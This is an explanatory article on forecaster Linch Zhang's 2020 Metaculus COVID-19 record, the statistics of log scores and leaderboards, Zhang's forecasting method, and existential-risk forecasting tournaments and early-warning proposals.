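# Linch Zhang's forecasting record and writing on AI risk

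## The forecasting record and what it shows

Linchuan "Linch" Zhang is a researcher and forecaster who writes about forecasting, artificial intelligence and existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Zhang became known in 2020 for forecasts about COVID-19 on Metaculus, a website where people give probabilities for future events and receive a score once the outcome is known. Most of Zhang's forecasting work appeared on the online forum of effective altruism (EA), a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. In 2026 Zhang published a four-step argument that AI could end in catastrophe. Readers who give that argument more weight because of Zhang's success as a forecaster are relying on the 2020 record, so this section covers what the record consists of and how much anyone can infer from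 it.

The main source for Zhang's early years is a public question-and-answer thread, *I'm Linch Zhang, an amateur COVID-19 forecaster and generalist EA. AMA* (2020). It lists undergraduate study in economics and mathematics, a data science internship at the plant-based meat company Impossible Foods, and a software engineering job at Google. Zhang had no professional background in epidemiology and said so in the thread's opening paragraph. Zhang then took a research post at Rethink Priorities, a think tank with roots in effective altruism. Its staff page, *Linchuan Zhang*, lists two articles on what forecasting could do for the long-term future and one on the cost of growing meat from cells. In *Early-warning Forecasting Center* (March 2022), Zhang proposed an organisation that would use short-range forecasts to help reduce existential risk. Zhang is now a visiting scholar at Forethought,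 a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, according to its profile page, *Linch Zhang*. Zhang is also a fund manager at the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants, and writes a newsletter called The Linchpin.

### Calibration, the log score and Metaculus points

Metaculus describes itself as a forecasting platform and "aggregation engine". Users answer questions such as whether a country will pass a given number of cases by a given date. The site combines their answers into a community prediction and scores each user.

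A good forecaster needs to be calibrated, which means that events they give an 80% chance happen about 80% of the time. They also need to distinguish likely events from unlikely ones. If half of 100 questions resolve yes, someone who answers 50% every time is perfectly calibrated, but their forecasts don't show which events are more likely. A more informative forecaster, also calibrated, might say 90% on fifty of the questions, of which 45 resolve yes, and 10% on the other fifty, of which 5 resolve yes.

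The log score captures both qualities. It is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so a perfect forecast scores 0 and all others score below 0. In the example, the person who always says 50% averages −0.69 and the more discerning one averages −0.33. The score is also what statisticians call proper, meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they really believe. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* illustrates this with the chance of rolling a six on a fair die. A forecaster who says 17%, close to the true probability, averages −0.45 per roll, compared with −0.54 for one who says 5% and −0.51 for one who says 30%.

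This rule penalizes confident errors heavily. Moving from 99% to 99.9% gains a forecaster about 0.009 if the event happens and loses 2.3 if it does not. A few bad misses can therefore wipe out the gains from a long run of good forecasts, so a short record can make an overconfident but lucky forecaster look better than they are.

In 2020 Metaculus ranked forecasters by points, a system it has since retired, rather than by average log score. The points had two parts. A fixed part depended only on the forecaster's own probability and the outcome. A relative part compared the forecaster with everyone else on the same question, using a mixture of the log score and a betting rule under which the forecaster in effect wagered against the other users. The relative part grew in proportion to log(1 + n/20), where n is the number of people predicting, so it counted about three and a half times as much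 on a question with 200 predictors as on one with 20.

Points accumulated from question to question, so a user could climb the rankings by being accurate, by answering many questions, or both. Metaculus has acknowledged that the old points "reward predicting many questions". In 2021 *Mantic Monday*, Astral Codex Ten's forecasting column, covered the complaint that the average prediction earned points, so users gained points by adding careless guesses to questions the crowd had already answered well. Anthony Aguirre, Metaculus's founder, replied that the platform becomes more useful as people make more predictions, and that a slightly generous rule encourages them to do so. *Challenges in evaluating forecaster performance* gives another reason to reward both accuracy and volume, which is that if only relative accuracy counted, forecasters would have a reason to keep good evidence to themselves.

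Aguirre's defence is reasonable for a site that wants a good community prediction, but it is less useful to an outsider who wants to know how accurate one user is. Zhang's rank dates from before November 2023, when Metaculus replaced the points with one score that compares a forecast with chance and another that compares it with other people's forecasts.

### The rankings of 2020

Zhang began forecasting in early March 2020. On 30 June, the date of the question-and-answer thread, Zhang reported ranking 11th of more than 1,000 people on Metaculus's COVID-19 questions, roughly the top 1%, and outside the top 50 on Metaculus as a whole. In the smaller COVID-19 tournaments, Zhang sometimes placed in the top 10 and sometimes outside the top 20. These rankings are self-reported and show the leaderboards at one moment.

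By then Zhang was also forecasting for pay. The thread calls this work semi-professional and mentions COVID-19 forecasting in a day job, but Zhang declined to take questions about it and did not name the employer or give any results. Someone thought the forecasts were worth paying for, but outsiders cannot score them.

Zhang's public forecasts covered a narrow range of time horizons. Zhang preferred COVID-19 questions two to eight weeks out to geopolitical questions about the coming years or technological questions about the coming decades, and had only recently grown more confident about forecasting the pandemic several months ahead. The other forecasters on these short-term questions seem to have been respectable competition. A commenter on *A quick and crude comparison*, an EA Forum post about epidemiologists' forecasts, wrote that by late April or May, generalists on Metaculus and the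 similar site Good Judgment Open generally did better than surveys of epidemiologists at predicting one week ahead. This is weak evidence, because it comes from a comment thread and concerns a very short horizon, but it suggests that a place near the top of the COVID-19 leaderboard reflected more than weak competition.

A reader asked what made Zhang a better forecaster than the 989 or more people ranked lower. Zhang rejected the premise, saying that some of them were probably better and some of the ten people ranked higher might be worse.

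Luck was part of the trouble. Forecasters near the top of the table differed in things like having said 90% where others said 80%, and there were too few questions to show whether that was skill. "Reality is often underpowered," Zhang wrote, using the statistical term for a study with too few observations to detect the effect it is looking for. The questions also overlapped. A forecaster who guessed correctly in March that a country would lock down early could be right about its cases, deaths and hospital admissions because of that one judgement.

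Zhang also pointed out that the ranking mixed activity with accuracy. Some of the top ten forecast every question on the site, while someone who answered fewer than ten COVID-19 questions and then left would rank low even if they were an excellent forecaster. This affects how to read "11th of more than 1,000", because the thousand include people who barely took part. Zhang attributed the high placing first to having probably answered more questions than most of the people below, and then to frequent updating. That habit had already lapsed, and by early July Zhang's oldest forecast had gone more than thirty days without revision.

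The choice of leaderboard also matters, because anyone who appears in several rankings can lead with the best one. A forecaster of average ability who enters five unrelated contests has about a 41% chance of finishing in the top tenth of at least one. Zhang called this a "garden of forking paths", a phrase statisticians use for the many choices that let a researcher reach a pleasing result, and listed the weaker placings next to the strong one. Listing them removes much of the worry. A top 1% finish is also much harder to get by chance than a top 10% finish, and the same forecaster would get one in those five contests only about 5% of the time. Zhang's overall placing below the top 50 is not strong evidence against Zhang either, since points accumulate and Zhang had been on the site for four months, while some rivals had been forecasting for five years or more.

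### How many questions it takes to tell two forecasters apart

A hypothetical calculation, not based on Zhang's forecasts, can illustrate Zhang's remark about 90% and 80%. Suppose a certain kind of event happens 90% of the time. One forecaster says 90% on every question and another says 80%.

| Outcome | How often | Log score for saying 90% | Log score for saying 80% | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
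| The event happens | 90% | −0.105 | −0.223 | +0.118 |
| The event does not happen | 10% | −2.303 | −1.609 | −0.693 |
| Average per question | | −0.325 | −0.362 | +0.037 |

The better forecaster gains about 0.037 per question on average, but the difference on any single question is either a small gain or a loss nearly six times as large, with a standard deviation of about 0.243. The worse forecaster, who says 80%, comes out ahead whenever more than about 14.5% of the events fail to happen. This happens about a third of the time after 20 questions and about one time in eight after 50.

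A common rough standard for ruling out luck is that the average gap should be at least twice its standard error, which here is 0.243 divided by the square root of the number of questions. An expected gap of 0.037 would meet that standard with about 176 questions (calculated from unrounded values). The largest Metaculus tournament on the virus in the spring of 2020 had around 52. Over 52 independent questions, the expected gap between these two forecasters would be only about 1.1 standard errors.

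Ten percentage points on every question is also a big difference between two people near the top of a leaderboard. If the second forecaster says 85% instead of 80%, the number of questions needed rises from 176 to about 650.

All of this assumes that the questions are independent, and Zhang's point was that they were not. Suppose they come in groups of five, such as questions about the same country, and that the score differences within a group have a correlation of 0.3. Each group then carries about as much information as 2.3 independent questions, and the number of questions needed rises from 176 to roughly 387. Even a much weaker correlation matters more if it runs through the entire set. If every pair of questions has a correlation above about 0.006, because all of them depend slightly on how the pandemic unfolds, the gap never reaches two standard errors, however many questions the forecasters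 answer. Metaculus says it can now change the weight of highly correlated questions in its tournaments. This is a partial remedy, because lower weights stop one lucky judgement from counting several times but do not add independent questions.

So nobody can tell from this evidence whether Zhang was really the 11th best pandemic forecaster on Metaculus, or the 3rd, or the 60th. A leaderboard needs far fewer questions to separate competent forecasters from poor ones than to rank the competent ones. By the same arithmetic, about 23 independent questions are enough to distinguish the 90% forecaster from someone who says 60% on the same events.

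Zhang reached a similar conclusion without the arithmetic. Zhang considers rankings "an okay proxy for minimal competence" and thinks that, without strong reasons to make an exception, one should probably not put much trust in forecasters below the 50th percentile in the relevant domain, and perhaps not in those below the 90th. Zhang ranked above both thresholds for COVID-19. At worst, Zhang was only moderately confident of being somewhat above average at medium-term forecasts of a new pandemic. Zhang's best guess was that the ranking reflected more skill than that, and that a significant part of this skill would carry over to other subjects.

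The record fits the first half of that guess fairly well, but there is much less evidence for the second half, and one of Zhang's own examples counts against it. On the few occasions when Zhang tried to forecast economic indicators, the results were worse "than even I expected". Zhang missed the rebound in US jobs in May 2020 and, in early July, was still confused about why share prices were so high. Zhang therefore mostly avoided financial and election questions, which was sensible but means that the 2020 record holds little evidence about how Zhang does in harder fields.

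Zhang also admitted to being wrong about the pandemic in Japan and "plausibly" in Pakistan, and gave both as examples of how an outside view, a forecast based on how similar cases turned out, can fail when one country departs from the pattern. These misses are hard to weigh because Zhang gave no probabilities for them. Under the log score, a forecaster who put 30% on what happened does far better than one who put 2% on it, though both might later describe themselves as wrong. The claim to good calibration is also hard to check. Zhang suspected that a strong intuitive sense of probability was one reason for the high ranking, but added that this could be arrogance, because there was not enough data to test it on real predictions rather than practice games.

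Zhang's average score relative to the community prediction on the same questions would be more informative than the rank, ideally with the number of questions, but the thread does not give this score. In the comments on *Some learnings I had from forecasting in 2020*, posted that October under the name Linch, Zhang thought that the best individual forecasters beat the Metaculus aggregate at the moment they make a prediction, especially if they have spent a while on it. Zhang was less sure that the advantage lasts, since the aggregate usually reflects new information sooner.

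The October post is mostly a warning against trusting forecasters too much. People in effective altruism would ask Zhang for a number, hear something like "I dunno, 10%?" after a moment's thought, and then treat the answer as a fully informed prediction and base decisions on it. Zhang thought this was clearly wrong, and that a reasonable person who had spent ten times as long on a question should trust their own judgement over Zhang's. Zhang also saw no clear line between good forecasters and superforecasters, whom the psychologist Philip Tetlock's group selected for high accuracy in its tournaments. Before taking up forecasting, Zhang had trusted superforecasters much more than other people in the movement. After six months of forecasting, Zhang no longer deferred to superforecasters but still considered their forecasts an important input.

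## How Zhang makes forecasts

Zhang's answers across the 2020 question-and-answer thread together describe a method for making considered forecasts, from choosing the question to reviewing mistakes afterwards.

### From choosing a question to reviewing mistakes

Zhang starts with questions that resolve soon, because forecasters learn little until they find out whether they were right. Zhang compared this with learning obscure games, where players find out within seconds or minutes whether something worked. In forecasting, Zhang could often form an opinion in under half an hour and check it a few days later, while it might take years to learn whether a research project was any good. Zhang also preferred easy questions in fields with little competition, and admitted that being unwilling to jump straight into harder problems was "something of a character flaw". Zhang called the early pandemic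 a near-ideal setting for forecasting, with fast feedback, plenty of true but scattered information, plenty of false information, and surprisingly few people competing to get the answers right.

Zhang then followed the data closely. At the peak, around late April and early May 2020, Zhang was tracking the spread of the disease, government policies and problems with the statistics in about 20 countries, and reading nearly every decent paper on COVID-19 fatality rates. Zhang thought very few forecasters went this far, and suspected that much of this knowledge did little to improve the forecasts. Zhang stopped when it became too much.

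Zhang usually started a forecast from an outside view. If 20 countries had epidemics with similar curves, Zhang needed good evidence before predicting that the next country would be different. People in many countries said theirs would be different, so Zhang gave that claim almost no weight.

Zhang made a similar comparison, between East Asia and Latin America, when a reader asked whether climate, behaviour or the number of people already infected mattered most for the virus's spread. Zhang was about 90% confident that current infections and their growth rate mattered most over a few weeks, and about 85% confident that behaviour mattered most after two months or more. East Asia had started with more infections, and Zhang saw no large differences between the regions in season, wealth or household size. By the end of April the regions looked very different, and Zhang attributed this to government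 measures and people's own precautions. The comparison is rough because the regions differed in other ways.

Zhang often made forecasts with only a few notes and a calculator, and guessed that higher-ranked forecasters were more inclined to build simple mathematical models. Zhang claimed to have an unusually fine sense of probability, in which 17% feels very different from 20% because the odds are about 1 to 5 rather than 1 to 4. Most people seem to work more coarsely. *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) studied the Good Judgment Project, Tetlock's team in a forecasting tournament sponsored by the US government, and found that when people changed a forecast, the most common changes were 10 and 5 percentage points.

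Zhang had too little data to test this on real forecasts. If the true chance is one in six, a forecaster who says so will have a log score only about 0.004 higher per question, on average, than one who says 20%. A test would need about 2,100 independent questions for that gap to reach twice its standard error.

The last step was to review mistakes, which Zhang thought most forecasters did much less. Many of Zhang's own mistakes seemed emotional rather than technical. Sometimes Zhang held on to a forecast out of arrogance, suffered for it, and then overreacted to minor news. At other times Zhang changed a forecast after a conversation, despite not being persuaded, because ignoring the other person seemed rude. If this diagnosis is right, Zhang wrote, forecasters may gain more from examining themselves than from learning statistics or collecting facts.

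### How a tournament winner worked

Lukas Gloor, whom Zhang credited with a plausibly stronger causal understanding of the pandemic, won the largest Metaculus tournament on the virus that spring and wrote an account of it. Much like Zhang, Gloor looked for countries where a similar situation had already played out, thought about what was different this time, and adjusted by intuition. Gloor distrusted complex models and did the sums with pen and paper. The work took several hours a day, and Gloor was relieved when the tournament ended. A couple of forecasts went badly after Gloor stopped following the news every day.

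One of Gloor's mistakes is a reason to doubt Zhang's suspicion that factual knowledge is overrated. For many days Gloor assumed that cases doubled every four days, before learning that in densely populated areas they doubled closer to every two and a half. Over two weeks, cases grow roughly 11-fold at the first rate and nearly 50-fold at the second, so one unchecked fact could ruin a forecast.

The similarity between the two methods is weaker evidence than it looks. Zhang's thread inspired Gloor's account, so the two are not fully independent. Both accounts also come from forecasters who did well, so they cannot show how many people worked the same way and did badly.

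### When to defer to other forecasters

Gloor and Zhang differed more in how they treated other people's forecasts. Zhang mostly opposed moving strongly towards them, and arguably moving at all, for fear of an information cascade, in which people copy the opinions they can see and add little information of their own. Suppose the first few forecasters on a question all read the same misleading article and say 80%. A later forecaster has evidence for 40% but says 70% out of respect for the others, and the next one does the same. The community prediction then looks like many people agreeing, although it mostly reflects one article. Atanasov and colleagues note that a cascade can make a group overreact even if no individual in it does.

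Zhang thought a decision-maker should act differently from someone making an independent forecast. When making a decision or presenting forecasts to a decision-maker, Zhang might use the wider community's view or highlight particular experts. An independent forecast helps others by adding information to the pool, but someone deciding whether to cancel an event needs the best available estimate and does no harm by drawing on other people's forecasts.

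As a forecaster, Zhang also left the serious thinking about the 2020 US election to FiveThirtyEight, a website that forecasts elections with statistical models, and usually deferred to any expert or forecasting group that had earned strong respect. This is consistent with the worry about cascades as long as Zhang doesn't submit forecasts on those questions, because only submitted forecasts affect the average.

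There is a good case for deferring more. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) reviews research on how to identify good forecasters, including a study in which 175 people forecast 11 events. People whose forecasts were closer to the group's consensus tended to be more accurate. The correlation was 0.66 when the researchers measured closeness and accuracy on the same questions, and about 0.44 when they used different questions for each. This does not show that moving towards the consensus improves a forecast, since good forecasters may end up close together because they read the evidence well.

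On some questions, the community gave less than 10%, but Gloor knew little about the subject and felt it would be inappropriate to go below 20%. After losing points this way twice, Gloor concluded that having no confident view is different from confidently disagreeing, and that it is better to accept the community's number when you have no confident view.

The log score also gives forecasters a reason to defer, because it rewards them for their best estimate and other people's forecasts are part of the evidence. Forecasters who ignore those forecasts give up some accuracy to keep the community prediction informative. They may avoid much of this loss by exchanging reasons. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (Mellers et al., 2015) reports that forecasters were more accurate when the Good Judgment Project assigned them to teams, where they shared news and criticised one another's arguments,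 than when they worked alone. Team members could share their forecasts, but the website did not systematically display them. Zhang could accept this kind of influence, having objected only to deferring to others when their arguments seemed implausible.

### When a forecast moves too much

Zhang advised forecasters to watch how much their forecasts move. Someone who goes from 20% to 80%, back to 20%, up to 75% and down to 40% in one day "probably didn't really believe it was 20% to start with". In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (2019), the economists Augenblick and Rabin proved a result that makes this warning more precise.

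The uncertainty of a forecast p can be measured as p(1 − p), which is zero at 0% and 100% and peaks at 0.25 when p is 50%. Movement can be measured as the sum of the squared changes in p. For a rational forecaster, who starts from the correct probability and updates by the laws of probability, the expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

This is because rational forecasters expect their next change to average zero. If they expected to say 30% tomorrow, they should say 30% today. For a single change from p to q, the movement minus the fall in uncertainty is (2p − 1)(p − q). Since q averages p, this difference averages zero, and so does its sum over any number of changes.

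For example, if a forecaster says 20% and then learns the answer, one time in five the forecast rises by 0.8, a squared change of 0.64, and four times in five it falls by 0.2, a squared change of 0.04. The average squared change is 0.16, the same as the starting uncertainty of 0.2 × 0.8. The forecaster in Zhang's example changes their forecast much more.

| Step | Change | Squared change |
|---|---|---|
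| 20% to 80% | +0.60 | 0.3600 |
| 80% to 20% | −0.60 | 0.3600 |
| 20% to 75% | +0.55 | 0.3025 |
| 75% to 40% | −0.35 | 0.1225 |
| Total | | 1.1450 |

The total is about seven times the 0.16 that a rational forecaster would expect by the time the answer is known, and this forecaster does not know the answer yet. At 40%, the uncertainty is 0.24, which is higher than at the start.

Such a path is evidence of over-updating but not proof, because the result concerns averages and a single path can be unusual. Movement is never negative, so if it averages at most 0.16, it can reach 1.145 at most about 14% of the time (0.16/1.145). A stricter limit comes from taking the swings one at a time. A rational forecast of 20% climbs to 80% at most 25% of the time, then falls back to 20% at most 25% of the time, climbs to 75% at most 27% of the time and drops to 40% at most 42% of the time. Multiplying these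 limits gives about 1 in 144. That figure is fair only if someone picked the pattern in advance, since almost any detailed path looks unlikely afterwards.

Someone who forecasts hundreds of questions may also see real reversals within a day, such as a report that a president has resigned, then a denial, then new reports. Careless entries also add movement, even if the forecaster's beliefs don't change. The first number may also have been wrong and the later updates sound, which is close to Zhang's own explanation. But this can explain only a limited amount of movement, since even a rational forecaster who starts at 50% should expect total movement of just 0.25.

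Real forecasters tend to revise their forecasts too much. Augenblick and Rabin examined the forecasts of 3,408 people on 291 geopolitical events and found 20% more movement than the fall in uncertainty justified. People who revised too much in the first half of a year tended to do so again in the second half. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. Zhang described both errors when looking back on past mistakes.

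### What research says about activity and practice

Zhang said that research has consistently found activity to be one of the strongest predictors of accuracy. This is true of how often forecasters update their forecasts, but not of how many questions they answer. Mellers and colleagues followed 743 forecasters over two years. The number of forecasts people made per question correlated with accuracy at 0.49, compared with about 0.2 for intelligence and for political knowledge. The number of questions they attempted had almost no correlation with accuracy. So answering more questions, the first reason Zhang gave for ranking highly in 2020, is not in itself a sign of better judgement.

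Atanasov and colleagues found that, among the 515 forecasters in their main analysis, those who made smaller changes to their forecasts were more accurate. The average change was 20 percentage points, compared with 11 for superforecasters. However, forecasters cannot improve simply by making smaller changes. Accuracy fell when the researchers recalculated the forecasts that way. People who made small changes did well mainly because their first forecasts were good and needed little correction. Frequent updaters' first forecasts were no better than other people's, but their later ones were. Zhang's frequent updating early in the pandemic probably helped in this way.

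Zhang also guessed, with a question mark, that practice and training explain more than 60% of the differences in forecasting success. Two findings give the general idea some support. In the experiments that Atanasov and colleagues describe, about an hour of training improved accuracy by roughly 8–10% over a season. Mellers and colleagues found that the correlation between accuracy and one intelligence test fell from 0.22 on the first 50 questions to 0.10 on the last 50, which suggests that practice partly makes up for differences in ability.

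The 60% figure still looks too high. In a study by Mellers and colleagues, updating, time spent on each question, training, teamwork, intelligence, political knowledge and open-mindedness together explained only about 41% of the variation in accuracy. The 100 best forecasters on the first 25 questions also stayed well ahead of the 100 worst for the rest of the two years, although both groups kept practising. The study did not measure how much practice people had before it began, so it cannot establish whether 60% is too high.

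### The stages of a useful forecast

Zhang thought people overrated accuracy, which is only part of what makes a forecast useful. Before anyone makes a forecast, someone has to notice an uncertainty that matters to a decision and that numbers could describe, collect data, and turn the uncertainty into a precise question, a step called question operationalisation. After the forecast is made, someone has to explain it to the people who will use it, then check it against the outcome.

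Leaderboards reward only the forecasting step. In 2020 Zhang thought there were more good forecasters than people willing or able to use them, and that skill at writing questions was scarcer than skill at answering them. David Manheim, a superforecaster who joined the discussion, said part of the difficulty was that people probably care about total infections, but confirmed cases are much easier to check. Another reader, Mark Xu, objected that making a question specific enough to forecast may remove most of what mattered to someone deciding how strictly to quarantine.

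A third reader, who lived in Hong Kong, asked when it would be safe to see family in the UK. Zhang was good at predicting national case counts, but he had no good general model or specific insight for this question, and he suggested some forecasters based in Britain.

Accuracy can also compete with other things that clients want. A forecaster who spends many hours on one question has less time for others, so slightly worse forecasts on ten questions may be worth more than one better forecast. Accurate numbers can also be hard to use. Zhang's example was stock prices, which are in a sense extremely accurate, although it takes a lot of work to learn from them how much to worry about a recession or a famine. Zhang also wrote that if clients trust the forecaster to judge the outcome fairly, the question can be less precise, which lets forecasters take on subjects that would otherwise be too vague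 to score.

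## From long-range probabilities to early warning

Zhang learned to forecast on questions that resolved within weeks. Metaculus also asks about events such as human extinction by 2100. In a 2020 EA Forum comment, Zhang, who had recently been one of Metaculus's most active users, called its estimates of existential risk "pretty suspicious". Less than two years later, Zhang proposed a way for forecasters to help reduce existential risk without having to answer such questions.

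### Zhang's doubts about extinction forecasts

Zhang complained that Metaculus users had no incentive to make these estimates accurate and no feedback to learn from. They also had little practice with low probabilities, partly because the site did not accept answers below 1% or above 99%. One of Zhang's comments had arguably moved the community's estimates by about 10%, although it "wasn't a very insightful comment by EA standards". Zhang did not say whether this meant ten percentage points or a tenth of the estimate. Either way, a crowd that had already thought through the arguments should not have moved so far because of an ordinary comment.

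Some users had talked about giving low answers because nobody would receive a bad score if humanity died out. Zhang hoped they were joking, but another active user thought several were serious.

The strategy does work for forecasters who care only about scores they live to see. Suppose a forecaster believes the risk of extinction is p and reports r. The log score is ln(1 − r) if humanity survives and ln(r) if it does not, so the expected score is p ln(r) + (1 − p) ln(1 − r), which is highest when r equals p. A forecaster who ignores the score after extinction drops the first term. The remaining term, (1 − p) ln(1 − r), rises as r falls, whatever p is, so their best answer is the lowest the site allows. The figures below are for someone who believes the risk is 10%.

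| Answer | Score if humanity survives | Score if it does not | Average over both outcomes | Average counting only scores received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.105 | −2.303 | −0.325 | −0.095 |
| 1% | −0.010 | −4.605 | −0.470 | −0.009 |

The 1% floor instead pushes estimates up, because someone who believes the risk is one in 10,000 has to overstate it. So Zhang's criticisms do not show whether the site's estimates were too high or too low. The incentive to forecast low also did not bring the average down to the floor. An updated version of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives Metaculus's mean estimate of extinction or near-extinction by 2100 as 5% in March 2026, with AI contributing about 3 percentage points, though a few very high answers can raise a mean.

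A reader asked Zhang what a panel of good forecasters would conclude after hearing all the arguments. The philosopher William MacAskill expected them to end up closer to his own, lower estimate than to the median view at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre that studied existential risk. Zhang was unsure, and had not been impressed by how good forecasters handled unlikely and unfamiliar events. Zhang guessed that the forecasters would move very close to the institute's median if they read the arguments carefully and thought hard about them. Zhang admitted to sharing the institute's view, and noted that people tend to overestimate how many others would agree with them.

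### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, soon tested something like this in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in separate groups of superforecasters and experts. The organisers next merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and participants debated again and resubmitted their forecasts. They typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023).

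For questions that would take decades to resolve, the organisers used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting other forecasters' answers. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes the basic version, in which organisers randomly assign accurate forecasters to separate teams and ask each team to predict the other's median forecast. The teams learn how they did within days. Their best strategy should be to give an honest best guess, since other careful people are probably working towards the same answer. The method also removes the reward for answering low and counting on never seeing the score. But Karger and colleagues acknowledge that two teams can agree because they share a misconception.

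In 2023, the institute published the main results in *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. Experts gave much higher estimates than superforecasters, and the gap in percentage points was widest for AI. The table also includes some later findings about accuracy.

| | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast of human extinction by 2100, any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Median forecast of extinction by 2100 from AI | 3% | 0.38% |
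| Average probability given to the AI progress that occurred, four measures | 24.6% | 9.7% |
| Share who dropped out | 51% | 19% |
| Share who had attended an effective altruism meetup | 42% | 9% |

Few participants changed their minds, even though the organisers paid them for persuading others. This is only moderate evidence against Zhang's guess about good forecasters, because he had imagined people reading the arguments closely, whereas participants later described slow exchanges of written comments, hasty notes and teammates they knew only by username. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views because they faced little risk of embarrassment over such distant questions. The researchers also found that the people most worried about AI overestimated other participants'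 forecasts of AI risk, which is the bias Zhang had admitted to.

Zhang's worry about low probabilities has better support. In a survey of the public, the median estimate of extinction risk fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million when the researchers asked for odds instead of percentages and gave different examples. An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants because they were more used to such numbers or had already formed a view. Even a much smaller effect could matter when the dispute is between estimates of 3% and 0.38%.

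By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved, and the institute reported on them in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025). Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall. Both underestimated progress in AI, superforecasters more so. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts had given it 8.6%. Both groups overestimated progress in green hydrogen and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air. Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming no change and one extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation.

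Accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with people's estimates of existential risk, so the superforecasters' track record is not a good reason to prefer 0.38% to 3%. The experts forecast AI progress somewhat better, but that is not enough reason to prefer 3%. It does weaken the superforecasters' case a little, because they more than quadrupled their estimate of AI extinction risk when asked to assume that very advanced AI arrives by 2070. The test was also limited, because many of the resolved questions were about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, where it is hard to tell good forecasters from cautious ones.

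### Reasons to use the forecasts anyway

People who fund research or write policy have to act on some view of these risks, even if they never put a number on it. Published estimates at least show them where they disagree with others. Some decisions also depend less on the disagreement than one might expect. When the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among different risks, both experts and superforecasters gave AI the largest share. But superforecasters at the end of the tournament put nuclear risk first when dividing a hypothetical $50 billion with no existing spending.

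Long-range disagreements can also help forecasters find useful short-range questions. In a later project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group at 0.12%. Together they looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most. The answers may not end the dispute, but people will have them while there is still time to act.

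Karger and colleagues had expected short-range forecasts to provide most of the benefit. They proposed looking for early-warning indicators, training people on probabilities below 1%, and using the log score because it penalizes calling a possible event impossible more heavily than other scoring rules do. In their example, which uses inputs they describe as guesswork, a policy against a biological threat cuts a 10% risk of extinction by 2 percentage points, or by 4.3 points with better methods. They also thought the most useful forecasters would probably be people who update quickly on short-range questions, rather than long-range visionaries. Four days earlier, Zhang had published a proposal for employing such people.

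### The Early-warning Forecasting Center

In March 2022, Zhang described a hypothetical organisation that would work like a hedge fund but turn information into probabilities instead of prices. It would concentrate on forecasts about one week to three years ahead, because Zhang did not know whether anyone could forecast well more than ten years ahead. Once mature, it would employ 50 to 1,000 people. Most would support the forecasters by building data systems, reading the news, writing precise questions or talking to the people using the forecasts.

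The forecasters would work in three kinds of team. "Cold" teams would review every question, including the chance of an extremely deadly pandemic in the coming year, once every 3 to 12 months. "Signal" teams would watch for news that should change the forecasts, such as unusual pneumonia cases in one city. "Hot" teams would then revise them, ideally within 24 hours. If the combined probability passed a threshold set in advance, the centre would alert trusted decision-makers, such as the grantmaker Open Philanthropy.

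Zhang tentatively defined an existentially threatening pandemic as a disease that kills everyone it infects, has no known cure, spreads from each case to more than four others and has already infected over 1,000 people. Zhang thought two or three weeks' notice of such a disease would be extremely valuable. Cases can multiply many times over in that period.

Zhang called the story "less clean for AI, but potentially more important". People already know roughly what to watch for with a pandemic, but nobody knew which signs would come before a decisive moment in AI, or before a point after which people could no longer change the outcome. Zhang hoped that researchers would be much less confused about this within ten years, and that a centre built in the meantime would be ready to forecast answers to the right questions once researchers had found them. This is a reasonable argument for preparing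 early, but it leaves the most important part of the AI plan, identifying the signs, to future research. If the decisive moment comes before researchers know the signs, the centre's forecasting skill will be of little use.

Zhang also considered three variants of the centre. It could gather its own intelligence from public sources, though this might attract unwelcome attention from governments. It could have its own crisis response unit, staffed mostly by people who work part-time until an emergency. Or it could sit inside a national government, probably that of the United States, which would give it more power to act but leave effective altruists with less control. Zhang's best guess was that the disadvantages of a government centre outweighed the advantages.

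### Private forecasts and public reasoning

The centre would keep its forecasts private by default. Zhang thought a market would waste a small group's time and some forecasts could reveal dangerous information. Privacy would also preserve what Zhang called an "epistemic edge", the advantage altruistic people have in understanding the future.

In the companion post, *Potentially great ways forecasting can improve the longterm future*, the same concern led Zhang to estimate only about a 60% chance of concluding, after about 1,000 hours of thought, that improving the general public's reasoning would do more good than harm. Many acquaintances seemed closer to 80–90%. Zhang argued that better reasoning makes people more effective at pursuing their goals, whether or not those goals are good. People worried about existential risk already seemed unusually interested in forecasting, and it may be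 easier to improve average forecasters than the best ones. Teaching everyone could therefore shrink the altruists' advantage.

This argument assumes that the people with the advantage are more benevolent and can use it without much help. A commenter who was 80–90% confident that better public reasoning is good replied that the answer depends partly on how much those people need to coordinate with others. For pandemics they need a lot of help, since a private group cannot close borders or approve vaccines.

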